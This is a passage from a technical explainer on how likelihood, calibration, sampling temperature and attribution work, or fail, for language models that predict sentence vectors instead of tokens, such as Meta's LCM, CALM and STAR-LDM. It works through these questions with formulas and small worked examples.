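The density also depends on the units. Halving every number in the vectors multiplies all densities by $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, without changing any text. This factor cancels when we compare two sentences in the same space, but the sizes of the regions don't cancel.

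Sentence vectors are separate points, so as a model fits them better, it concentrates its density more tightly around them, and that density can rise without limit. A high density may therefore show mainly that the model has learned where sentence vectors lie.

### Choosing the best sequence of sentences

Barrault and colleagues suggest that an LCM could use beam search over whole sentences, as SONAR's decoder does over tokens, if it could sample several vectors and score each one. It could then drop a sentence that seemed good at first but led to a poor continuation.

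The decoder's probability would be a bad score for this. It would be about the same for the approval and the rejection, however strongly the context favoured one of them. It would also be higher for short sentences. If every token has a probability of 0.97, a six-token sentence scores 0.83 and a twenty-token sentence scores 0.54. Dividing the log probability by the number of tokens would correct for length, but the score still wouldn't reflect which sentence the context favoured.

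A token model such as GPT-2 could score the decoded sentences in context, as it does for the mutual information measure. The program would then choose sentences by the token model's probabilities, and the LCM would only supply the candidates. The program could also group the samples by meaning and continue from the largest group. This needs no likelihoods, and the share of samples in that group is a rough measure of confidence in the choice. But if every sample means something different, there is no largest group.

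### Whether sentences are the better unit

Token probabilities aren't a clean measure of confidence in an ordinary model either, because, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* points out, they mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing. Suppose a token model has written "The application was" and gives these probabilities:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| approved | 0.30 |
| accepted | 0.25 |
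| granted | 0.20 |
| rejected | 0.15 |
| refused | 0.10 |

No single word has a probability above 0.30, yet the model assigns a probability of 0.75 to a favourable decision. The gap between 0.691 and 0.790 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that this difference between the probability of a word and the probability of a meaning matters in practice.

Confidence scores for whole answers can also be poorly calibrated. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested many uncertainty scores for token models, including some based on token probabilities and some based on repeated sampling. Both types had large calibration errors, although most of the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, likewise call models' confidence estimates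 poor predictors of success. They link part of the problem to ambiguous questions, and they improved calibration by fine-tuning models along internal directions that represent ambiguity.

An LCM's design could in principle help, because the predictor handles the content and the decoder handles much of the wording. But SONAR vectors preserve a good deal of the exact wording, so some of the variation among sampled vectors is still in phrasing. If the division were complete, "approved" and "accepted" would share a vector, and sampled vectors would differ only in meaning.

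This seems a good argument for measuring uncertainty over sentences, but a weak one for predicting sentence vectors. A developer can just as well sample whole answers from a token model and group them by meaning. The token model also gives the probability of each answer and each word, which an LCM doesn't.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether token models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of trivia and maths questions.

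Nearly all base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on the maths questions and made the base models underconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good results to the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by giving slightly less probability to every wording of its most probable answer. Training should find this easy improvement, as long as the model can predict, before it starts answering, what kind of answer it will give. It often can't when the answer depends on a long calculation, which would explain the trouble with step-by-step reasoning.

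The argument depends on a training loss that rewards a model for matching the true probabilities. Next-token training uses such a loss, but some later training methods don't. In a comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than the third, which was trained on preferences between answers.

It is unclear how far this carries over to sentence vectors. Base-LCM predicts a single point, so it has no distribution to calibrate. Quant-LCM-d learns its code probabilities with the same kind of loss as a token model, which is a reason to expect them to be reasonably calibrated over codes, though not necessarily over meanings. Shao and colleagues train with an energy score, which is best on average only when the predicted distribution matches the true one, so the same reasoning might apply to their model.

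A diffusion LCM learns from squared error on noisy vectors. An ideal one would reproduce the true frequencies if sampled without guidance and with full noise. Meta's usual settings probably make the samples too similar, which would make the system overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves a token model's probabilities unchanged, so their results don't cover distortion from sampling settings, even in token models. Meta fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter LCM on example answers rather than preferences, which may have harmed calibration less.

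There appear to be no published calibration results from 2025 or 2026 for models that predict sentence vectors. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) tests calibration on a related problem, using the embeddings that search engines use to match queries with passages. Giving each embedding a spread instead of a single value reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.063 to 0.036 for one encoder and by similar amounts for others. But judging whether a passage fits a query is much easier than predicting what a text will say next.

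The test by Nakkiran and colleagues would work on a diffusion LCM without major changes, because it needs only samples. With 50 samples per question, the standard error of an estimate near 0.5 would be about 0.07, and averaging over many questions would remove much of that error. Running the test once with Meta's settings and once without guidance would show how much of any overconfidence comes from the settings rather than the model.

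## Scoring and sampling text without a computable likelihood

Besides judging single outputs, developers use likelihoods to compare models by perplexity, test them on multiple-choice questions and adjust how random their output is. These last three uses need the probability of a text or the softmax used to compute it, so none works unchanged on an LCM.

### Three routine jobs and one training signal

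Perplexity can rank any two token models with the same vocabulary on the same text. The LCM's measures only partly replace it, because a model can lower its L2 distance by predicting the average of plausible next-sentence embeddings, or raise its mutual information by repeating the context.

A token model can be scored on a multiple-choice test without generating text. The program feeds in the question followed by each candidate answer, adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and picks the answer with the highest total. If "her ticket" gets −3.1 and "her umbrella" gets −9.4, the program records "her ticket" as the model's answer.

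Temperature controls randomness. The program divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/T}}$$

Setting $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities, so if "six" was six times as probable as "noon", it becomes 36 times as probable. An LCM's predictor has no logits to divide by $T$. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that several systems that generate vectors, including the LCM, all need special decoding procedures or decoders.

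Barrault and colleagues think the missing softmax also matters during training. A token model's usual loss is cross-entropy, or $-\log p_y$ for the correct token $y$. Its slope with respect to the logit of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. If the correct token is "noon" at 0.05 and the model gives "six" 0.30, a training step pushes the logit of "noon" up with a strength of 0.95 and the logit of "six" down with a strength of 0.30. Every wrong token gets a push in proportion to its probability. Squared error only pulls the prediction towards the true vector. The wrong sentence never enters the calculation, even if its vector is very close.

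Barrault and colleagues expect this contrast to be critical for tasks that demand accuracy, such as multiple-choice questions, code and mathematics, and they write that continuous diffusion can't include it. The argument is plausible, but none of their tests cover such tasks.

### CALM: one vector for every four tokens

Shao and colleagues at Tencent's WeChat AI built replacements for perplexity and temperature that need only samples. Their Continuous Autoregressive Language Model (CALM) predicts one vector for each group of $K$ tokens, usually four. A group can cross a sentence boundary. For example, "The train leaves at" would be one group, and the next would contain "noon", the full stop and the first two tokens of the following sentence.

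A small autoencoder with 75 million parameters turns each group of four tokens into a vector and back, without seeing the surrounding text. Its decoder computes logits for all four positions at once and takes the most probable token at each. Ten numbers per vector were enough to recover over 99.9% of tokens. SONAR's task is much harder because it has to fit whole sentences into vectors that also match across languages.

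With such a compact code, however, a small error in the vector could produce four unrelated tokens. Shao and colleagues therefore made the encoder output a mean and a spread for each number and drew the vector at random from that distribution. They also hid 15% of the input tokens and 15% of the vector's numbers during training. The final vectors have 128 numbers with a typical spread of 0.3, and the decoder recovers over 99.9% of the tokens from these noisy vectors.

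One of these changes, a penalty that keeps the vectors' distribution close to a standard bell curve, did harm at first. It turned 71 of the 128 numbers in each vector into pure noise, and the language model trained on these vectors did worse than one trained with a plain autoencoder. Setting a minimum penalty for each number fixed this. Together, the changes raised the score on BrierLM, Shao and colleagues' own measure, from 3.99 with the plain autoencoder to 4.70. They say it is practically impossible to train a good model on vectors made only for reconstruction, which seems too strong given that the plain autoencoder led to a score of 3.99.

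The predictor is a transformer followed by a small network that makes up about 10% of the parameters. This network combines the transformer's output with random noise and produces a vector in a single pass. New noise gives a new vector, so drawing another sample takes little compute compared with the 40 diffusion steps of an LCM.

CALM also decodes each vector into tokens, which the transformer takes as input for the next step. When Shao and colleagues fed the vectors back directly, as an LCM does, the score fell from 4.70 to 3.25. The vectors contain almost all the information about the tokens, but the transformer apparently doesn't extract it well.

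### A loss that compares samples

In place of cross-entropy, CALM uses an energy loss, which in its simplest form is

$$\mathcal{L} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x - y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

Here $y$ is the true vector, and $x$ and $x'$ are two independent samples from the model. The first term rewards samples close to $y$, and the second rewards samples that differ from each other.

We can try this on Anna's two equally likely continuations, the noon sentence at (2, 0) and the cancellation at (0, 2):

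| What the model produces | Average distance to the truth | Average distance between samples | Energy loss | Same loss with squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average, (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 2.83 | 4 |
| Always the noon sentence | 1.41 | 0 | 2.83 | 8 |
| Each sentence half the time | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4 |

All three models are equally far from the truth on average, so their losses differ only in the second term, and the model with the right frequencies has the lowest loss. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper when only the true distribution minimizes it on average.

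With squared distances, a model that always outputs the average gets the same loss as one that samples correctly. Shao and colleagues also tested this case, and the BrierLM score fell to zero. This supports the explanation that Base-LCM fails because it averages, although the result comes from a different model.

They draw eight samples from the model at each step and compare them with 100 draws from the encoder's distribution for the true group. Using only two model samples cut training compute by 18% but lowered the score from 4.70 to 4.37. They also tried replacing the energy-trained network with diffusion or flow matching, a related method. Both scored lower, and diffusion needed many steps to produce valid output.

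### BrierLM: a score from two samples

The energy loss can't compare different models, because its size depends on the vector space. Shao and colleagues needed a measure in terms of tokens. They started from the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In the form they use, higher is better:

$$\text{Brier}(P, y) = 2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2$$

$P(y)$ is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Used alone, it would reward overconfidence. If the train leaves at noon on 60% of days and at six on the others, an honest forecast gives the true time an average probability of 0.52, while a forecast of noon with certainty gives it 0.60. The second term corrects this, so the honest forecast has an average Brier score of 0.52 and the overconfident one only 0.20.

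Both parts of the formula are also probabilities of events that we can observe by sampling. A sample from the model equals $y$ with probability $P(y)$. Two independent samples are both $x$ with probability $P(x)^2$, so the chance that they agree on anything is $\sum_x P(x)^2$. We can therefore draw two samples and compute

$$\mathbb{1}[x_1 = y] + \mathbb{1}[x_2 = y] - \mathbb{1}[x_1 = x_2]$$

where each term is 1 if the two items match and 0 otherwise. On average, this equals the Brier score exactly.

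Suppose the model would write "noon" with probability 0.5, "six" with 0.3 and "one" with 0.2, and the true word is "noon". The formula gives $2 \times 0.5 - (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62$. The samples give:

| Two samples | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "noon" both times | 0.25 | 1 |
| "noon" once | 0.50 | 1 |
| The same wrong word twice | 0.13 | −1 |
| Two different wrong words | 0.12 | 0 |

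The average is $0.25 + 0.50 - 0.13 = 0.62$ again, and we never had to know any of the model's probabilities.

BrierLM applies this to sequences of one, two, three and four tokens, takes the geometric mean of the four scores and multiplies it by 100. Long sequences rarely match, so scores are low and a reliable estimate needs a lot of text. The model that scored 4.70 overall scored 21.81 on single tokens but 1.25 on sequences of four. If 3% of positions gave a nonzero value, reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 30,000 positions.

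Token models can also be sampled, so Shao and colleagues could compute both BrierLM and cross-entropy for their token models at many points in training. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated (linear −0.966, rank −0.991), with a negative sign because lower cross-entropy is better. This is good evidence that BrierLM tracks progress in ordinary models, but nearly any sensible measure improves as a model trains, so high correlations are easier to get. The comparison also could not include CALM, because its cross-entropy cannot be computed.

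Cross-entropy and the Brier score can give different results for rare words. If one model gives the true word a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001, their cross-entropies at that word differ by 4.6 nats, while the first term of the Brier score differs by only about 0.02. A model that is bad at unusual names might therefore do better on BrierLM than its perplexity would suggest, if its perplexity could be computed.

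For an LCM, exact matches between whole sampled sentences would be too rare to be useful. A developer could instead compare the first few tokens of each sentence, or check whether the samples mean the same thing, as semantic entropy does.

### What CALM gains

Shao and colleagues trained token models and CALMs on about 230 billion tokens and tested them on Wikipedia articles. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations:

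| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10<sup>20</sup>) | Compute per token written (10<sup>8</sup>) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model S | 281M | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Token model M | 465M | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Token model L | 849M | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM-M | 371M | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM-L | 735M | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM-XL | 1.82B | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

"Continuous Autoregressive Language Models" emphasises that CALM-M scores close to the smallest token model with 44% less training compute and 34% less compute for generating text. The saving in generation also holds at the largest size. CALM-XL scores 8.53 using 9.4 units of compute per token, while a token model with the same generation budget would score about 7.6, based on linear interpolation between the M and L token models.

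The training advantage is less clear. By the same kind of estimate, a token model with CALM-XL's training budget would score about 8.5, the same as CALM-XL. CALM-XL's score was still rising faster than the token models' late in training, so a longer run might favour it.

With one token per vector ($K = 1$), CALM needs more compute than a token model and performs worse. Predicting vectors evidently lowers quality somewhat, and the benefit comes from taking fewer steps. Going from one token to two nearly halves the compute for a slight loss in quality, and four is the best setting reported. Eight tokens caused a larger drop, which the paper tentatively attributes to the size of the model. An average sentence is longer than eight tokens, so the problem is harder for an LCM.

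### Temperature from repeated samples

CALM's temperature method uses the same idea as the Brier estimate. To sample at $T = 0.5$, it draws two samples and keeps the result only if they are identical. Otherwise, it discards both and tries again. An output with probability $p$ appears twice with probability $p^2$, so the accepted outputs have exactly the squared and rescaled probabilities that the softmax method would give.

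If three possible groups of tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. After rescaling to sum to 1, the accepted outputs have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. For $T = 1/3$, the program needs three identical samples, and for $T = 1/n$ it needs $n$.

Other temperatures below 1 need a second stage. For $T = 0.4$, the exponent is 2.5. Two matching samples give a candidate and account for the 2. The program then keeps drawing until the candidate appears again, but after the $i$-th miss it restarts from the first stage with probability $0.5/i$. Shao and colleagues prove that the candidate survives this second stage with probability $p^{0.5}$, which accounts for the remaining 0.5 in the exponent. The method can't make the output more random than the model already is.

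The cost depends on how often samples agree. At $T = 0.5$, the average number of draws is

$$\frac{2}{\sum_x p(x)^2}$$

which is about 4 in the example above but 2,000 if a thousand groups are equally likely. A cheaper approximation draws one batch and counts the matching pairs in it. If ten samples contain one group three times, another twice and five others once each, there are three pairs of the first and one of the second. The program picks the first with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. If nothing repeats often enough, it relaxes the requirement.

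In experiments, CALM could trade accuracy against variety almost exactly as a token model does, but the batch size mattered more than the temperature setting. With $T$ set to 1/3, a batch of 100 behaved like a softmax temperature of 0.6, and a batch of 200 like 0.5. The approximation becomes exact only for infinitely large batches, so at these sizes the effective temperature is well above the one the user sets.

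Large batches also remove much of the saving in computation. Since the sampling network has about 10% of the parameters, drawing 100 vectors should take roughly ten times the computation of a full pass through the model, to produce only four tokens. The draws can run in parallel, so the user might not wait ten times as long.

The batch method would work less well for an LCM, because two sampled sentences rarely match word for word. When no sample repeats, the method picks one at random, which is ordinary sampling.

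### STAR-LDM: bounding the likelihood

The other approach is to compute a bound on the likelihood. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR-LDM, which adds a planning stage to GPT-2 Large. The model reads a prompt, samples a sentence vector (the plan) for the continuation in 50 diffusion steps, then generates the continuation token by token. Unlike SONAR's decoder, its decoder takes both the prompt and the plan as input.

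The probability of an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ again requires an integral over every possible plan $z$. Lovelace and colleagues avoid it with a variational lower bound. They take a distribution $q(z \mid A)$ that is easy to sample, in this case the encoded answer with some noise added:

$$\log p(A \mid Q) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid A)}\left[\frac{p(A \mid z, Q)\; p(z \mid Q)}{q(z \mid A)}\right]$$

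$$\ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid A)}\left[\log p(A \mid z, Q)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid A)\,\Vert\, p(z \mid Q)\big)$$

The first line only rewrites the integral, since $q$ cancels. The second line holds because the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs.

The first term of the bound is the ordinary sum of token log probabilities, given the question and the plan. The second measures how far the answer's plan is from the plans the model predicts for this question. To estimate it, the program adds noise to the answer's vector many times and checks how well the model predicts that noise. The predictions should be more accurate when the answer suits the question. Lovelace and colleagues use 16 random draws for the first term and 128 for the second, whereas a token model needs a single pass per answer.

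A lower bound on log probability can rank answers in the wrong order. If two answers have true log probabilities of −5 and −6 but their bounds are loose by 3 and 1, the bounds are −8 and −7, and the less probable answer ranks first.

The score used in the tests isn't strictly a bound either. Lovelace and colleagues leave out a small term that compares the noisiest vectors with pure noise, and they write that the bound stays valid without it. This seems to be a mistake, because removing a penalty raises the estimate, possibly above the true value. The omission would hardly affect the ranking of answers if the term is about the same for each one. They also divide the token term by the answer's length, as people often do with token models. This improves results but is another departure from the bound.

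#### The noise level in the score

The score also depends on how much noise the plan contains when the decoder reads it. With less noise, the decoder can read the answer almost directly from the vector, so the token term improves. But the second term has to cover more noise levels, so its penalty grows. These two changes would cancel exactly only in an ideal model, so in practice changing the noise level can change which answer scores highest.

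Lovelace and colleagues set the log of the signal-to-noise ratio to −2 for all their tests, so only 12% of the mixture is signal. They report that tuning the ratio for each test would raise the scores. A published result therefore applies to one noise level, and anyone comparing two such models would have to fix that level in advance.

#### Results on multiple-choice questions

These are the percentages of correct answers on five of the eight tests, without any training on the tasks, and the average over all eight:

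| Model and score | CommonsenseQA | Social IQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC Easy | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (0.77B) | 36.6 | 42.1 | 42.9 | 69.2 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 35.7 | 43.2 | 50.9 | 71.1 | 54.0 | 46.7 |
| STAR-LDM, token term only | 35.2 | 42.2 | 44.0 | 69.3 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
| STAR-LDM, diffusion term only | 48.7 | 46.8 | 37.9 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 47.0 |
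| STAR-LDM, both terms | 49.8 | 46.8 | 39.0 | 66.1 | 55.0 | 47.6 |

STAR-LDM has the best average score and a large lead on CommonsenseQA. Its diffusion term, which is based on squared error, did better on its own than the token probabilities of a larger model. This is some evidence against the view that multiple-choice questions need the contrast in a softmax loss.

But the combined score is below even GPT-2 Large's on HellaSwag, where models choose the right ending for a passage, and on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. The wrong answers on these benchmarks may be closer to the right ones in the vector space, as with "six trains" and "two trains". If so, Barrault and colleagues may be right about questions that depend on small details. Code and mathematics would be the obvious next test.

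The token term is weak by itself, probably because the decoder receives a noisy copy of the vector for the answer it has to score. Having its vector makes a wrong answer easier to generate, just as it does a correct one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the scoring method. STAR-LDM had further training on 16 billion tokens, and its 956 million parameters exclude Sentence-T5, the separate encoder that turns the answers into vectors and may contain information that GPT-2 lacks. The reported margins of error, about 0.1 points on the average, cover only the random draws. Still, the experiment shows that a diffusion loss can rank answers usefully. One could try the same on a diffusion LCM by encoding each candidate with SONAR and measuring how well the predictor removes noise from it in context.

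### Why there is still no probability for each word

BrierLM compares models over a whole test set, and the variational score compares complete answers. Neither can be broken down into a probability for "noon". At a single position, the Brier estimate is always −1, 0 or 1, and is meaningful only as an average.

A word's log probability is the log probability of the text up to and including it, minus that of the text before it. The variational score gives only a lower bound on each of these, and the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the word's log probability. For example, suppose the true values are −6.0 and −5.0, so the word has a probability of 0.37. Valid lower bounds could be −6.5 and −6.8, and their difference of +0.3 would imply a probability of 1.35.

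Both systems do compute token probabilities in their decoders, but these probabilities have the same problem as those in an LCM. Lovelace and colleagues measured how much STAR-LDM's token probabilities changed when they replaced pure noise with a clean plan, using two stories about a carnival. Probabilities rose most for words specific to each story, such as "ring toss" and "gold fish" in one and "mirrors" and "funnel" in the other. A high probability for such a word may therefore only mean that the plan already contained it.

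The lack of a computable likelihood affects training as well as inspection. Reinforcement learning usually improves a language model by raising the log probability of outputs that earned a reward, and distillation trains a small model to match a large one's probabilities. Shao and colleagues write that CALM can't supply these probabilities directly, and they leave sample-based versions of both methods to future research.

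## Attribution: tracing an output word to the input

*Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining transformer models, defines attribution as estimating how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Attributing an output word requires only a score for that word, not the probability of the whole text, and an LCM's decoder computes a logit for every word it outputs.

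Both methods described earlier, changing an input word and computing a gradient, can in principle work on an LCM. But the effect of an input word passes through three separate models before reaching an output word, which makes the results harder to interpret than in a token model.

### From input word to output word

Suppose the context contains "timetable" and the output contains "noon". SONAR's encoder turns the sentence with "timetable" into a context vector $v_m$. The predictor reads this vector along with those of the other sentences and outputs the predicted vector $\hat v$. The decoder then computes the logit $z$ of "noon" from $\hat v$ and the words it has already written. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that stands for "timetable" at the encoder's input, the chain rule gives

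$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial z}{\partial \hat v}}_{\text{decoder}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial \hat v}{\partial v_m}}_{\text{predictor}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial v_m}{\partial e_i}}_{\text{encoder}}$$

Each factor is a Jacobian, a table of how fast each output number changes with each input number. The predictor's Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about a million entries, for each context sentence. The decoder's Jacobian has only one row because its output, $z$, is a single number.

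To see how the factors interact, take vectors with two numbers and an input word with one. Increasing the word's number raises the first number of the context vector at a rate of 0.2 and the second at a rate of 0.8. The predictor passes on half of any change in the first number and a tenth of any change in the second. The logit of "noon" rises by 2 per unit of the first number and falls by 1 per unit of the second:

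$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = 0.20 - 0.08 = 0.12$$

The word mainly affects the second number of its sentence vector, but the predictor hardly uses that number. So a word can affect the sentence vector a lot and the output very little, and an analysis of the encoder alone would not show this.

The formula treats the words before "noon" as fixed. *Interpreto* recommends generating the text first, then passing it to the library as the target to explain, and the same approach would suit an LCM. Beam search has no useful gradient, because a small change in the vector either leaves the chosen sentence unchanged or replaces it with another. For the same reason, the gradient stops wherever a program decodes a prediction into text and encodes it again. If the program feeds predicted vectors straight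 back into the model, the gradient continues, and "timetable" can affect the fifth sentence through a fourth that the program hasn't decoded.

### Where the trace becomes unreliable

SONAR's encoder averages its token lists into one vector, so the derivative of the sentence vector is the same for every token's list $h_t$:

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial h_t} = \frac{1}{T}\, I$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $I$ is the identity matrix. The averaging step gives no reason to credit one position over another. We could split the vector into its summands, $h_t/T$, and see which ones affect the predictor's output. But the list at "noon" also contains information about the rest of the sentence, so each summand corresponds to a position rather than a word. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* about methods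 that match the token lists of two texts.

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) breaks the token lists down further, into components that the method learns from data and that are meant to be interpretable. Averaging preserves such a breakdown. If each list is approximately a weighted sum of components $d_k$, then so is the sentence vector, with the average weights:

$$h_t \approx \sum_k a_{tk}\, d_k \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx \sum_k \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_{tk}\right) d_k$$

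If one component stood for dates, we could see how strongly a sentence vector contains it and which positions it came from. Part of the date component might come from the position of "leaves", if the encoder has already copied the date there. To trace the component to the input words, we have to follow the gradient back through the whole encoder. The gradient accounts for the encoder's mixing of information between positions, but only for small changes to the input.

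Diffusion causes a different problem because each run of a diffusion LCM starts from random noise, and Barrault and colleagues add more during the run. In the Two-Tower model, the context also influences each of the 40 steps. To compute the predictor's Jacobian, we have to fix all the noise and follow the gradient through every step, and the result holds only for that noise. The result also depends on the guidance setting. The default guidance of 3 triples the context's direct effect at each step, before a rescaling that Barrault and colleagues also apply.

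Even an exact gradient can miss a word's effect. In the earlier example with two possible continuations, an ideal diffusion model always ended at either the noon sentence or the cancellation, depending on the starting noise. Suppose that "timetable" raises the share of runs that end at the noon sentence from 50% to 70%. It does this by switching some runs from one sentence to the other. But for nearly every starting noise, a tiny change to the context leaves the final vector where it was, so the gradient is close to zero, and so is the average over many runs. A real LCM's output probably varies more smoothly, but the better it separates the two sentences, the less of the word's effect its gradients reflect.

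A third difficulty is that the decoder can add words that have no source in the input. A method that divides all the credit for an output word among the input words will still assign a source to these words. A decoder trained to tolerate noise also produces the same text from a range of nearby vectors, which should make its gradients small.

Attention weights don't isolate each sentence's influence on an output word, although they would be much simpler to use. They determine how much the Two-Tower model's second network draws on each position in the context, but the first network has already mixed every position with the sentences before it. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) also cites earlier research which found that attention weights alone don't explain a model's predictions.

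### Removing one sentence at a time

A cruder method that suits an LCM well is to delete one context sentence, rerun the predictor and see what changes. SONAR encodes every sentence separately, so deleting one leaves the other vectors unchanged. Deleting sentences also takes fewer reruns than deleting tokens. The median article in XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, has 445 tokens but only 30 sentences.

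*More Than Words* (2021) applies the same idea to models that classify text. It scores each sentence either by dropping whole sentences or by adding up the scores of the tokens in it. Only the first method is easy for an LCM, because the second needs token scores, which are hard to get.

For an output word $w$ and a context sentence $s_m$, the effect of the sentence is

$$\Delta_m = P(w \mid \text{all sentences}) - P(w \mid \text{all sentences except } s_m)$$

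and with a diffusion LCM we can estimate both probabilities by counting samples. Using the same random starts for both contexts removes some of the chance variation.

Suppose the context has three sentences:

1. Anna's train leaves on 3 May from platform 13.
2. She has packed a blue suitcase.
3. Her brother will meet her in Lyon.

The LCM then writes "Anna will travel on 13 May.", which is the wrong date. With invented numbers, 100 runs on each version of the context might give these counts:

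| Context | Runs with "13 May" | Runs with "3 May" |
|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 62 | 21 |
| Without sentence 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without sentence 2 | 60 | 23 |
| Without sentence 3 | 57 | 24 |

The wrong date clearly depends on the first sentence, while the drops of 2 and 5 in the other rows could easily be chance. But the first sentence contains both a 3 and a 13, so removing it removes both. The predictor may have combined the platform number with the month, or it may have produced a vector with an unclear date that the decoder happened to turn into 13. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

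To narrow down the cause, we can first give the vector of sentence 1 directly to SONAR's decoder. If the decoder still writes "13 May", the error probably doesn't come from the predictor. If it writes the sentence correctly, the vector contains the right date, and the predictor may have failed to extract it. We can also decode the predicted vector into French. A date of "13 mai" would suggest that the error is in the vector rather than the English wording, although the same decoder writes both languages and could make the same mistake in each.

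The most direct test is to change "platform 13" to "platform 9" and encode the sentence again. If most runs now produce "9 May", the platform number is the source. If most produce "3 May", the number 13 may have been interfering with the date, or the new vector may be easier to read. Changing one word can shift all 1,024 numbers of the vector, and numerical text is among the most fragile in SONAR, so we can't be sure that changing the platform leaves the representation of the date unchanged.

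Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the others. Without sentence 1, "she" in sentence 2 no longer refers to anyone, which may cause some of the change in the output. Replacing sentence 1 with "Anna is going on a journey" would remove the date but keep the subject.

Removing single sentences also fails if the context repeats a fact. Suppose two sentences give the date, and either one is enough to make it appear in 90% of runs. Removing one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. SHAP, a method that *More Than Words* also uses, avoids this by averaging a sentence's effect over different subsets of the others. Here, each sentence gets 45 percentage points, the average of 90 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second. But 30 sentences have about a billion subsets, so in practice SHAP uses a small sample of them.

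Even removing one sentence at a time takes a lot of computation with a diffusion LCM. Testing 30 sentences with 100 runs each, plus 100 runs on the full context, means generating 3,100 vectors. At 40 steps per vector and two predictions per step, tracing one output sentence takes 248,000 predictions. Base-LCM would need 31, one for each version of the context.

### Token scores for sentence embeddings

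Researchers have developed token-level attribution for sentence embeddings, but mainly to explain why two sentences have similar vectors. This needs a special method because the usual similarity score multiplies the two vectors together, so a word's contribution depends on the words in the other sentence. Opitz and colleagues explain that the method must therefore attribute the score to pairs of words.

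Möller and colleagues do this with what they call integrated Jacobians. They start from a reference input $r$ with no content, a row of padding tokens as long as the sentence, and move in a straight line from there to the actual input $a$. Adding up the encoder's small changes along the way gives the whole change in the sentence vector:

$$\text{encode}(a) - \text{encode}(r) = J_a\,(a - r), \qquad J_a = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\, \text{encode}(r + \alpha(a-r))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

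$J_a$ is the average Jacobian along the line. This avoids a weakness of ordinary gradients, which only describe the encoder at one point. Möller and colleagues then shift all the vectors so that the reference has the vector zero. With a second sentence $b$, the similarity becomes a sum over pairs of input numbers:

$$\text{encode}(a)^\top \text{encode}(b) = \sum_{i,j} (a - r_a)_i\,\left(J_a^\top J_b\right)_{ij}\,(b - r_b)_j$$

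Adding up the terms for each pair of tokens gives a table with one score per pair. In one example, the method matches "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other.

A program has to approximate the integral using a finite number of points on the line. It can check the approximation by adding up the scores, which should equal the similarity. With one encoder based on MPNet, 50 points were enough to trace the similarity back to layer 9 with an error of about 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 points, and the scores for the earliest layers hadn't begun to converge at 2,500. An equally deep encoder based on RoBERTa did better, with an error of about 0.01 at the input. Because encoders of the same depth can differ this much, it is hard to predict how many points SONAR's 24-layer encoder would need.

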